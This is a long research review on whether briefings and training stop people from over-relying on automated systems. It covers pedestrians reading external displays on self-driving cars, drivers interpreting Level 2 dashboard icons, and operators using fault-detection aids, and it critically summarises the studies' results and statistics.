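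Ratings of safety, trust and confidence fell sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. Holländer and colleagues also compared the two groups across all the trials. The averages do not support their conclusion that even one malfunction "severely influences" perceived safety and confidence, because the group that saw the mismatch gave higher ratings, 4.31 against 3.88 out of 5 for safety and 4.01 against 3.56 for confidence in the car. They also appear to have analyzed 108 ratings from nine people as if they came from 108 people. The drop in the ninth trial is better evidence than this comparison that people noticed the malfunction.

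Noticing the display's mistake did not necessarily change what participants believed about the car. In the final questionnaire, seven of the nine said that the car had behaved as they expected, and nobody told the examiner that the display had made a mistake. A pedestrian may react correctly to a failure and still not conclude that the display can be wrong. Holländer and colleagues recommend training that reminds people that the technology can fail, but they did not test it.

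### Signals for someone else

A car that slows down near a pedestrian may be slowing for a traffic light, a parked van or another person. Tran and colleagues say that when several pedestrians are near one vehicle, the most pressing issue is whom the display addresses. A lone pedestrian also has to work out whether the display is meant for them.

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, studied this question with 30 people in virtual reality. Participants stood beside a one-lane road, with a queue of cars at a red light 34 metres to their left. Two cars approached from the right, and participants were to cross between them if they felt comfortable doing so. The second car always slowed down. In 24 of every 30 trials it stopped for the pedestrian, and in the other six it braked more gently and drove past to join the queue.

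Each participant did 30 trials with no signal, 30 with a slowly pulsing cyan light band and 30 with flashing headlights. The signal came on whenever the car began to slow, whatever the reason. Nobody explained either signal. The light band was new to the participants, but British drivers commonly flash their headlights to let someone go first, even though the Highway Code does not allow this use. Familiarity with flashing headlights therefore took the place of a briefing on what they meant.

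When the car was very far away or had almost stopped, the decision was easy. The table shows how often people set off when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and its intention was uncertain.

| Signal | Car stopping for the pedestrian | Car slowing for the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

People could tell the two kinds of slowing apart to some extent, since they set off about twice as often when the car was stopping for them. Flashing headlights made them set off more often in both situations, but Lee and colleagues found no sign that the headlights changed how well people told the two apart. This is unsurprising, since the headlights flashed in both.

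All 14 collisions were with cars that were slowing for the traffic light. Eleven happened with the flashing headlights, about 6% of those trials, compared with less than 1% for the other two conditions combined. The difference was statistically significant, but only five people accounted for all the collisions, so the exact rates are not very reliable. Lee and colleagues had already excluded a sixth person, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 such trials.

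The unexplained light band had no detectable effect on whether people crossed in the uncertain range. In the earlier Leeds experiment, people who had read what a light band meant crossed sooner in response to it and followed it when it was false. Lee and colleagues draw a similar comparison with earlier research, and suggest that people act on a striking signal only after an explanation or long experience. If so, briefing people only on what a signal means contributes to the danger of a false signal, since pedestrians seem unlikely to over-rely on a light that means nothing to them. This is an inference from separate experiments with different light bands, equipment and road layouts. No single experiment has compared briefed and unbriefed people when the signal is wrong.

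Pedestrians can draw the wrong conclusion from a display that accurately shows only what the car is doing. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (Eisele, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) compared a light that meant "I am braking" with one that meant "I intend to yield to you". Participants watched videos of an approaching car and indicated when they would start to cross. Both lights helped them recognise that a car was yielding. But participants repeatedly took the braking light to mean that the car intended to yield when it was slowing for another reason.

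Participants rated the two lights similarly for user experience, so a preference survey would not have shown that one was more misleading. The most useful thing to tell pedestrians about a braking light might be that it does not mean the car has detected them.

### What people infer from an unlit signal

People who know that a light means yielding will also draw conclusions when it stays off, which can be useful. In the experiment by Eisele and colleagues, both displays drew attention to a car's failure to yield by staying unlit. Another video study, *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs*, tested two displays with 25 people. One communicated explicitly that the car would not yield and the other did so implicitly, and both worked better than no display.

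How much an unlit signal reveals depends on how many cars have the light. Suppose that a share *y* of approaching cars yield, that a share *s* of the yielding cars show a light, and that cars which do not yield never show it. The probability that an unlit car will yield is then

P(yields | unlit) = *y*(1 − *s*) / [*y*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *y*)]

In the ordinary trials in Leeds, two-thirds of the cars yielded and three-quarters of those showed the light. The table keeps *y* at two-thirds and varies *s*.

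| Share of yielding cars that show the light | Probability that an unlit car will yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 75% (as in Leeds) | 33% |
| 95% | 9% |

An unlit car is probably not going to stop if nearly all cars have the light, but the missing light means almost nothing if few cars have it. A briefing that correctly explains the unlit signal this year could therefore be wrong in ten years, even if the displays themselves stay the same. Pedestrians might adjust without being told. In his doctoral thesis, *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, Eisele (2025) reports that exposure to displays changed how people behaved around vehicles, including ordinary ones with human drivers, and that the size of the change depended on how common the displays were.

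People can also make the more dangerous mistake of treating the absence of a signal as a sign that the way is clear. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) created such a case in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, using videos of a car park. Participants imagined they were about to walk across an empty parking space. A steady light on the approaching car meant only that it was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would yield. Normally, a car with the steady light drove past the space, while a car with the sweeping light began to turn into it. In one malfunction, the steady light stayed on while the car turned into the space. The light was still accurate, since the car was driving itself, but a participant who had learned the pattern could have expected the car to drive past.

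### When the display and the car's motion disagree

A briefing can advise pedestrians to check the display against the car's movement. This works best when the movement is easy to interpret, but the display seems to influence pedestrians most when the movement is unclear.

Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, showed 23 people videos of a car slowing from 50 km/h to a stop. The car braked mildly and steadily, late and hard, or gently at first and then hard. In some videos, a screen on the front displayed "please cross" in green Chinese text. Participants swiped up or down on a tablet to show how willing they were to cross at each moment. In interviews, participants said the gentle-then-hard braking was confusing because the car seemed to be yielding but then kept up a fairly high speed.

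The text increased willingness to cross under all three patterns and reduced the differences between them. Three seconds before the car stopped, the text had its strongest effect under the confusing pattern and no detectable effect under late, hard braking. Tian and colleagues conclude that a display is most useful when the car's motion leaves its intention unclear. But the car stopped every time, so greater willingness to cross was always justified in the end. If the text had been false, the same influence would have been harmful, and greatest when pedestrians were least able to notice the error.

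Earlier studies disagree about which cue people follow when a car's display conflicts with its motion. Tian and colleagues cite a 2022 online study by Lau and others, which found that people may trust the display too much and rely too little on the car's motion. They also cite research by Dey and others, which found that people judge what a vehicle will do mainly by its motion. The Leeds result suggests that both can happen in the same situation, since about a third of the participants walked out because of the light and the rest did not. A group average can easily hide this kind of split.

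The disagreement may also depend on timing. If the light comes on well before the car would need to brake, the car's motion can't yet contradict it. By the time the lack of braking is obvious, a person who set off immediately is in the road. The advice to "check that the car is slowing" is therefore incomplete unless people are also told to do this before they set off.

### Repeated malfunctions and age

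Hensch and colleagues included older people, whom most of these experiments leave out. They analysed data from 19 participants aged 18 to 40 and 17 aged 65 or over. The briefing explained thoroughly what the signals meant but did not mention malfunctions. Participants read explanations, watched short videos, answered a control question and could consult the written explanation throughout.

Participants rated their trust on a scale of 1 to 7 after the explanation, after 18 videos in which the light and the car always matched, and after another 18 that included six mismatches. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 and then fell to 4.04. The feeling of safety fell from 5.69 to 4.22. Self-rated vigilance towards the display rose only from 88 to 91 out of 100, though it had little room to rise.

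The older group trusted the display more overall than the younger group, with an average of 5.17 against 4.29. Hensch and colleagues see a tendency towards over-reliance, which is worrying because older pedestrians react more slowly and suffer worse injuries. The evidence for over-reliance is only partly convincing. Malfunctions reduced older people's ratings of usefulness and satisfaction less than younger people's, but the difference in how far trust fell was not significant (*p* = 0.193). The older group may have been more positive about the display from the start.

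More importantly, these ratings do not measure over-reliance, which is a behaviour. Participants could press a key when they would no longer cross, but this task was meant to keep them from getting tired, and the researchers did not analyse whether the responses were appropriate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether older people would follow a false signal more often. Hensch and colleagues suggest that older participants may have found it harder to remember how often the display had failed when they gave one rating for a whole block of 18 videos. If so, a briefing that states an error rate once might also work less well for them than a simple rule about what to check.

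### Does quick recovery make displays safe?

A defender of external displays could argue that they do little harm because pedestrians still watch the car, and a rare false signal leads them to watch it more closely. Most of the Leeds participants stayed off the road at the first failure, and nine in ten did at the second. In the traffic-light experiment, 13 of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of three blocks, and participants waited longer before crossing as they gained experience with the signals. Eisele's thesis concludes that speed and distance remain crucial to crossing decisions and that displays complement them.

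The argument is good evidence that people do not follow displays blindly for long after seeing one fail. But participants in a simulator can walk in front of a car, give it a low trust rating and try again. On a real road, a pedestrian may not survive the first failure, so the 36% matters more than the 9%.

Rapid recovery of trust can also be reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a success rate from experience: (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). After 18 correct lights, it gives 95%. One failure reduces this to 90%, and six more correct lights bring it back to 93%. Trust in the light should therefore fall only a little and stay slightly below its old level, much as it did in the early group. The extreme ratings during the failure were probably a reaction to fright rather than an estimate of the light's reliability. However, a 93% chance that the light is correct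 is still far too low to justify stepping in front of a moving car.

Real displays would presumably fail much less often than one time in 19, which would mean fewer accidents but also fewer chances to learn from failures. Lee and colleagues mention research in which drivers in Malaysia, where turn signals are often unreliable, paid more attention to how other cars moved, while British drivers relied heavily on the signals. A very dependable display could likewise leave pedestrians out of practice at checking the car's movement. In Leeds, participants entered the road earlier as they gained experience with the working light. Hensch and colleagues cite a study by Faas and others in which trust in a display kept rising over three weeks.

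The 36% figure could be too high or too low for real streets. People may take more risks when the car is virtual, which would make it too high. But the participants only had to watch one car on a single lane. A pedestrian who also had a phone, a child or a second lane of traffic to watch would have less attention for checking the light, which could make the figure too low.

The simulated car drove on regardless of who was in front of it, while a real one would usually try to brake. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expect automatic emergency braking to reduce the harm, depending on how early the car detects the pedestrian and predicts that they will cross. Braking would probably help most when the light is meant for someone else and the sensors have a clear view of everyone nearby, but it would not help a pedestrian the car had not detected.

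## Does training help drivers read partly automated cars' displays?

Training helps drivers read some parts of a partly automated car's display but not others. In the experiment closest to this question, people who had a short introduction to the dashboard icons were better at recognising that the automatic steering had disengaged, but no better at recognising that the cruise control had not yet detected a vehicle ahead. Training usually raises drivers' scores on quizzes about these systems. There is much less evidence that it makes them take over when they should, and the main trials from 2025 compared different kinds of training without an untrained group.

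A pedestrian at the kerb sees an unfamiliar car's light once and has a few seconds to decide, whereas a driver sees the same icons for hours and has to notice when one changes, usually while looking at the road.

### Dashboard icons

Most of this research concerns Level 2 automation on the SAE International scale. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to intervene. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, while lane centring keeps the car in the middle of its lane. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) cites road tests of five Level 2 systems by the motoring organisation AAA. About once every 8 miles, a system left its lane, failed to slow down or made a similar error. Lane-keeping errors made up 73%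 of these incidents.

In *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, explains the icons in a 2017 Mercedes E-Class. A steering-wheel icon is green while lane centring is steering and grey when road conditions have made it inactive. It sometimes flashes yellow briefly in between. A car icon is green when the cruise control has detected a vehicle ahead and grey when it has not. These icons show the system's current state but not how close it is to its limits.

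*Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people understood this display. Eighty participants watched videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint. Half saw a simple dashboard layout and half a complex one. Before the videos, half of all participants had a brief orientation to the icons. After each video, participants answered questions about what the two systems were doing and, if a system was inactive, why. The table combines the results with IIHS's account.

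| State of the system | Without the orientation | With the orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control had changed the speed or detected a vehicle | Almost everyone understood | No detectable improvement |
| Cruise control had not yet detected a vehicle ahead | Most people struggled | Most people still struggled |
| Lane centring was temporarily inactive | Most people struggled | Many people recognised it |
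| Why lane centring was inactive | Understanding was poorer | Understanding was better, but many still could not explain it |

The two results for cruise control have different explanations. Nearly everyone already understood a change of speed, so the orientation could teach them almost nothing about it. People had much more to learn about the undetected vehicle, but the orientation did not teach it to them.

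Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training helps people detect notifications that may require them to act, but not ones that show a continuing status. This does not quite explain the result, because a driver may also need to act when the car has not detected a vehicle ahead. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says that if the system misses a vehicle because of a hill or a curve, the driver has to be ready to brake.

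A simpler explanation may be that the grey car icon is ambiguous. It looks the same when the road is empty as when the system has missed a vehicle, so drivers have to look at the road to tell which is the case. Explaining what each icon means could therefore be enough for the grey steering wheel, which drivers can interpret without checking the road, but not for the grey car. A briefing could add that drivers who see a vehicle ahead while the car icon is grey shouldn't expect their car to slow down for it.

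The orientation appears to have worked partly by directing people to the right icons. It changed which parts of the display they used to judge what the systems were doing, and people who used relevant parts were more accurate. The orientation also improved usability ratings for lane centring, but the choice of layout did not.

However, the participants were not driving, and they knew that questions would follow each video, so they probably looked at the display more than someone an hour into a motorway journey would. The experiment shows that trained people can recognise inactive lane centring when they are looking for it, but not that they would notice the change while driving. This is one reason to favour the other remedy that IIHS discusses, making the warning more obvious. A sound would reach a driver who is not looking at the dashboard, although drivers often find sounds annoying.

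### Names and descriptions

Many drivers have an idea of what a system does before they see its display, sometimes from little more than its name. IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, so many drivers would have needed the manual to correct what they had assumed from the name.

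In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) randomly assigned 90 people from the Washington area to groups that received different types of training on a test vehicle's Level 2 system, according to a summary by the US Department of Transportation. Zhang, Kim and Brennan report that the format of the training did not significantly affect knowledge, but that people who learned in the vehicle used the system better than those who learned from written instructions or a video.

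What an introduction emphasises can matter as well as its format. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024) examined how branding and training materials affected what people expected. Training that emphasised the system's capabilities rather than its limitations made people overconfident, even when the information was accurate, according to the summary in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

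In a 2013 study, Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 participants one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. The realistic one covered all the potential failures, the idealised one mentioned none, and the third was wrong. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a work on how people adapt to automation in cars, concludes that incorrect and incomplete mental models become more realistic with experience. But the more effort people need to correct them, the less they trust and accept the system. An idealised description raises trust at first, but trust then falls steadily as people run into unexpected limitations.

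A trust rating taken just after a briefing is therefore a poor measure of the briefing's quality. Someone who has heard only about the system's strengths may give it a higher rating than someone who has heard about its failures, but after a few drives the second person may give the higher rating. Although experience eventually corrects false beliefs, waiting for it to do so can be dangerous. A driver who thinks cruise control brakes for stationary vehicles may learn that it doesn't while approaching one.

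What drivers learn about one car may also not apply to another. Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared owner's manuals from 12 carmakers and found that adaptive cruise control had different names, such as Dynamic Radar Cruise Control, Distronic Plus and Smart Cruise Control. The speed at which it became available ranged from 25 to 45 miles an hour.

### Manuals and tutorials

Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, gave each of 24 participants an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial or only generic information about the system. Participants then used the controls in a driving simulator. The simulated car offered Level 2 automation and Level 3, in which the car watches the road but the driver must be ready to take over. An experimenter rated how well participants switched between levels, from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help).

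| Task | Generic information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from manual driving to Level 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Switch from manual driving to Level 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Move up from Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Move down from Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The manual and the tutorial both made it easier to switch the automation on, although the tutorial's benefit for Level 3 was small. Neither helped people move down from Level 3 to Level 2, the only task in which the driver took back responsibility for watching the road. Each group had only about eight people, so the differences between the manual and the tutorial are not very reliable.

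The ratings mostly measure how well people operated the controls. Operating them better is a real gain in performance, but it is not the same as noticing that a system has dropped out. There was also little to teach about how the display showed that the system was available. In Forster and colleagues' results, people who had received only generic information already agreed strongly that it showed drivers this, with an average rating of at least 6 on a scale that went up to 7.

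Another type of display, called a takeover request, signals the driver to take control immediately. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017), in *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust*, note that most, but not all, experiments on these requests first trained participants to respond to them. This inconsistency makes the experiments hard to compare, and the training may hide how drivers respond to their first request. A car buyer who has never seen a takeover request could react more slowly than the published reaction times suggest.

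The timing of instruction may affect what drivers do later. In *First encounters with the automated vehicle* (2023), 32 people learned to use a simulated car with Level 2 and Level 3 automation. Half received a tutorial during their first drive, and the other half received the same information beforehand. Three weeks later, everyone drove again without help and experienced a silent failure, in which the automation fails without warning. Both groups had developed adequate mental models and trust in the car, but the tutorial during the drive helped people deal with the failure. This is one of the few results in which instruction improved driving when the automation failed. It doesn't show that people read the display better, since a silent failure has no signal to read.

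### Quiz scores and use on the road

Zhang, Guo and colleagues recruited 36 middle-aged and older people with no experience of adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance, and gave each person 30 minutes of training. Twelve read owner's manuals, 12 studied a short illustrated summary on a tablet, and 12 practised in a driving simulator. The simulator group encountered eight situations in which the systems may fail, such as a motorcycle ahead, a vehicle cutting in, fog and faded lane markings. Within a week, everyone drove a rented car on real roads, mainly highways, for 30 to 40 minutes.

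All three groups learned a lot. The table gives the estimated multiple-choice scores for middle-aged women, the reference group in the statistical model.

| Training | Before | Immediately after | After the road drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | 17% | 66% | 63% |
| Illustrated summary | 16% | 83% | 76% |
| Simulator | 24% | 64% | 66% |

The summary's advantage over the manual was barely significant right after training (*p* = 0.048) and no longer significant after the drive (*p* = 0.128). On the true/false questions, the manual group did at least as well as the others. The conclusion that short summaries work best therefore rests mainly on one comparison, although a driver would surely prefer a summary to a full manual.

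On the road, people who had studied the summary switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang, Guo and colleagues interpret this as safer and better-informed use. But a system has to go off before a driver can switch it on again, so frequent activation could mean that drivers sensibly took over before difficult stretches and then handed control back, that they were experimenting with the buttons, or that the system kept dropping out. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to record what was happening on the road each time and whether the driver should have been in control. The activation counts show that training changed how people used the systems, but not whether it reduced over-reliance.

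### Knowledge without better decisions

Zhang, Kim and Brennan came closer to measuring reliance by scoring whether drivers switched off a system when it reached one of its limits. They ran two simulator experiments, each with 60 drivers. The systems were adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance and a Level 2 combination of cruise control and lane centring.

The first experiment varied the content of the training. Everyone watched a video that explained the controls, the icons and the systems' limitations. One group of 20 received only this video. Another also learned about overtrust, distraction and loss of awareness, and a third received corrections to their answers on a quiz they had taken before the video.

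The corrections appeared to help a lot. Scores on cruise control rose by 29 percentage points in the group that received them, compared with 12 for the basic video and 11 for the lesson on overtrust. However, the quiz after the video repeated the questions from the first quiz. The group that received corrections had already seen the right answers, so some of its improvement may come from remembering them.

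In the simulator, the three groups performed about equally well, making 68% to 72% of their decisions correctly. The situation affected their decisions much more than the training did. Nearly everyone (98%) switched off cruise control in heavy traffic, but only 43% did so in a dark tunnel, and 48% switched off lane keeping when the lane markings faded.

The scoring has a problem, because the simulated systems kept working properly in all of these situations. A driver who left cruise control on in the tunnel, saw that it was working and kept watching the road was scored as incorrect. In interviews, a few participants said they had left a system on because they saw nothing go wrong. As in the image experiment by Hochman and colleagues, a response was correct if it matched what the designers intended, whether or not it turned out well. The test measured whether people remembered and applied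 a rule from the video, which is only part of good reliance.

A display of the car's uncertainty could help in a situation like the tunnel, where the ordinary icons show only that the system is on. Drivers would probably need a separate briefing on this display, because they have to know whether to watch more closely or take control when the car's confidence is low, and how often low confidence is followed by a failure.

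The lesson on overtrust had one apparent benefit for driving. People who received it kept a steadier lane position during the difficult situations than people who received the corrections (*p* = 0.016). But the analysis had 346 degrees of freedom for 60 people, so it seems to have counted repeated measurements as separate people, as the first analysis of the Toyota Stadium ratings apparently did.

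The same lesson did not detectably reduce trust, which averaged about 60 out of 84 both with and without it. Satisfaction was 0.18 with the lesson and 0.59 without it, on a scale from −2 to +2, so the lesson may have made the systems less appealing. Participants gave these ratings after a drive in which the systems worked perfectly, so any effect of the warning on trust may have worn off by then.

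The second experiment varied how people learned. Participants either watched a video or sat in a Hyundai on a test track. In each setting, half saw a demonstration and half practised. In the table, the knowledge scores are averages across the three systems, and the decisions are totals across nine situations.

| Training | Knowledge afterwards | Correct decisions | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
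| Video, demonstration | 85% | 71% | 58 |
| Video, practice | 89% | 70% | 66 |
| In the car, demonstration | 93% | 67% | 62 |
| In the car, practice | 89% | 68% | 52 |

The group with the highest knowledge score made the fewest correct decisions, and the group with the lowest score made the most. A training provider therefore could not have used the quiz to predict which group would decide best. The differences in decisions are small enough to be due to chance, so they do not show that knowledge makes drivers worse.

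Trust was also a poor guide to how well people performed. People who practised with a video trusted the systems much more than people who practised in the car (*p* = 0.001), but their decisions were about equally good. Despite their lower trust, drivers who had practised in the car were not quick to intervene. When cruise control reached a limit, they took about 10 seconds to switch it off, compared with about 6 seconds for those who had watched a demonstration in the car. The groups also differed in age, with 13 of the 15 people in the video practice group between 25 and 34, so the type of training may not explain all of the difference in trust.

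Zhang, Kim and Brennan tentatively suggest that training in the car helps in situations similar to those on the test track, such as sharp curves and construction zones, but their counts only weakly support this. With cruise control on a sharp curve, 18 of the 30 people trained in the car made the right decision, compared with 19 of the 30 trained by video. In the construction zone, the counts were 18 and 17. The gap was larger for the Level 2 system on a sharp curve, 29 to 23, but one gap of that size among nine situations could easily be due to chance.

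There were 28 collisions in 540 trials. Twelve happened on the curve with cruise control, most often because drivers did not anticipate the curve or did not realise that the system would not slow down enough for it. Eight happened in heavy traffic, the only situation in which the researchers made cruise control fail. In that situation, 90% of drivers made the right decision, but some of the collisions involved drivers who recognised the limitation but switched the system off too late.

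Training may still help drivers despite these results. Neither of the 2025 trials had an untrained group, so all the kinds of training may have improved decisions by a similar amount. Earlier findings are mixed. Zhang, Kim and Brennan cite a 2019 study by Boelhouwer and others in which information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. They also cite a 2012 study by Koustanaï and others on collision warnings, in which simulator practice led to safer behaviour and higher trust than a manual did. Both may have improved because people had practised responding to the warning itself.

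## Does telling people how often automation fails prevent over-reliance?

Telling people that an automated aid can fail does not reliably stop them from following it when it does. In simulated flying and control-room tasks, people who knew that their aid was imperfect still overlooked problems it had missed and followed instructions that contradicted their gauges. Experiencing a failure during training helps more, but mainly against the same kind of failure. Pilots did better when a display showed the system's confidence level in each case.

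People often fail to distinguish between four ways of telling users that a system can be wrong. The examples below show how each might look for an alarm that detects and diagnoses faults.

| Intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| State an average reliability | A trainer says that the alarm detects 94% of faults. |
| Show confidence case by case | The display gives 60% confidence for the current diagnosis. |
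| Let trainees meet real failures | During practice, the alarm stays silent while a fault develops. |
| Warn people about over-reliance | A trainer explains that operators tend to obey alarms without checking the gauges. |

### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka divide over-reliance on automation into two errors. In an omission error, the operator fails to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite seeing information that contradicts it. They call the tendency to make these errors automation bias. A related term, complacency, means checking the automation too little. An operator can be complacent for years without making an error if the aid keeps working.

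*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how many omissions an aid causes. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. For half of them, an aid announced these events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

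People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while people without it missed 0.18 of the same six. People with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from about 84 to 89 of the 100 events. A briefing that made people ignore the aid would have removed this benefit.

On average, participants thought that the aid announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. People can therefore underestimate a system's reliability and still over-rely on it, so correcting their estimates may not prevent over-reliance.

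Participants who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer omission and commission errors (correlations of −0.35 and −0.44). Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, in which those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. People who check the gauges will notice more wrong instructions, so a low opinion of the aid may be a result of checking rather than a cause of it.

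### Stating an average reliability

People can use a stated reliability well when they already know that two sources disagree. In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student decided which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Most choices followed the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference for either.

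Skitka concludes that commission errors happen mostly because people don't check the other information, not because they check it and dismiss it. If so, telling operators how often the automation fails helps them decide which source to believe, but does not make them look for a second source. The students in this experiment did not have to look for one, because the story gave them both readings.

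Telling people an aid's average reliability also helps when its message looks the same in every case. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a combat identification aid, which helps soldiers avoid firing at their own side. The aid recognises friendly targets by their transponders and reports everything else as "unknown", so a soldier has to judge how likely an unknown target is to be hostile. The researchers told half of the 24 participants how reliable the aid was. When the reliability changed, this half adjusted their willingness to treat a target as hostile more appropriately than the other half did. In a 2016 study by Walliser and others, participants supervised four drones that identified targets automatically. Knowing the overall success rate led them to use a more suitable strategy and perform better.

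Both results suggest that stating an average can improve decisions. In these tasks, people had to decide how much weight to give the aid in general, and an average can inform that decision. An operator with reliable gauges instead has to find the few cases in which the aid is wrong.

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) tested automation that was 75% reliable. They told one group of participants the true figure, another that it was 90% reliable, and a third that it was 60% reliable. Participants then used the automation over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

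At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, those told 90% judged the actual reliability of 75% accurately, but those told 60% underestimated it throughout. The three groups used the automation in much the same way. A trainer who understates a system's reliability for safety may therefore leave people with a lasting false belief without making them more careful. The belief in the 90% figure might have lasted longer if failures had been rare, since people who see automation fail a quarter of the time soon have evidence against it.

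Even a correct average can mislead, because it combines cases when an alarm sounds with cases when it is silent. Suppose an alarm monitors 1,000 periods of operation, 50 of which contain a fault. It detects 45 of the faults but also sounds in 95 of the 950 normal periods.

| What the alarm does | Periods | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| Stays silent | 860 | 855 | 99.4% |
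| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

An operator told that an alarm is 90% reliable could expect nine out of ten alarms to be real, when fewer than one in three are. A briefing that gives both figures would be more useful, although they change if faults become more or less common.

### Described and experienced reliability

People can learn how often a system fails from a description or from using it, and they may act differently on the same failure rate depending on how they learned it. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap.

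When failures are rare, users' experience often seems to contradict an accurate briefing on the failure rate. If a system fails in a share *f* of cases, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent uses is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For example, if a system fails in 1% of cases, someone who uses it 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two phishing experiments in which participants judged emails with the help of an automated warning system. The researchers varied how reliable the system was, whether participants were told how reliable it was, and whether they got feedback that let them learn its reliability from experience.

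Feedback improved the calibration of both participants' trust ratings and their behaviour, while the description affected only the ratings. Chen and colleagues also found this difference between feedback and description when failures were common, so the rarity of failures cannot be its only cause.

Feedback is harder to provide outside the laboratory. An employee who deletes a suspicious email may never find out whether it was genuine, and one who falls for a fraudulent email may not find out for weeks. Training can supply this missing feedback.

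### Showing confidence in each case

A pilot who knows how often an aid is right on average still doesn't know whether it is right this time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, therefore tested a display of an aid's current confidence. The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. A wrong diagnosis matters because ice on the tail and ice on the wings can require nearly opposite responses.

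Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, was more likely to reverse a first response that was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

Like the pedestrian who watched for braking, these pilots had a cue that helped them tell when to rely on the system. If the aid had displayed just as much confidence when it was wrong, the display might have led them to follow bad advice. The experiment compared two kinds of information available in flight, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from explaining the confidence display beforehand.

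### Meeting failures in training

Trainers can also let people experience the aid's failures in a setting where those failures do no harm. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this experience with a verbal warning. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that automatically controlled conditions such as oxygen and pressure. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an aid normally raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair.

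Participants could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the previous four minutes. They had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after 10 seconds, so the researchers could count the checks instead of relying on what people remembered. Participants also had two side tasks that competed for their attention. The experiment had three stages:

1. On the first day, everyone spent four hours learning to diagnose and manage faults without the aid.
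2. On the second day, everyone practised with the aid for an hour, after a warning that it could fail and that they should check it. The aid detected all ten practice faults for half of the participants but missed two for the others. Participants recorded the faults they noticed, and an experimenter told them how well they had done.
3. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a false diagnosis for the 14th.

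Bahner and colleagues measured complacency in two ways. The first was how many readings people checked per minute in the two minutes before a fault, when the aid indicated that all was well. The second was how thoroughly people verified a diagnosis before ordering a repair, measured as the share of the necessary readings they checked. One participant did not follow the instructions, so the results cover 23 people at most.

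| Measure | Warned that the aid could fail | Warned, and met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before a repair | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

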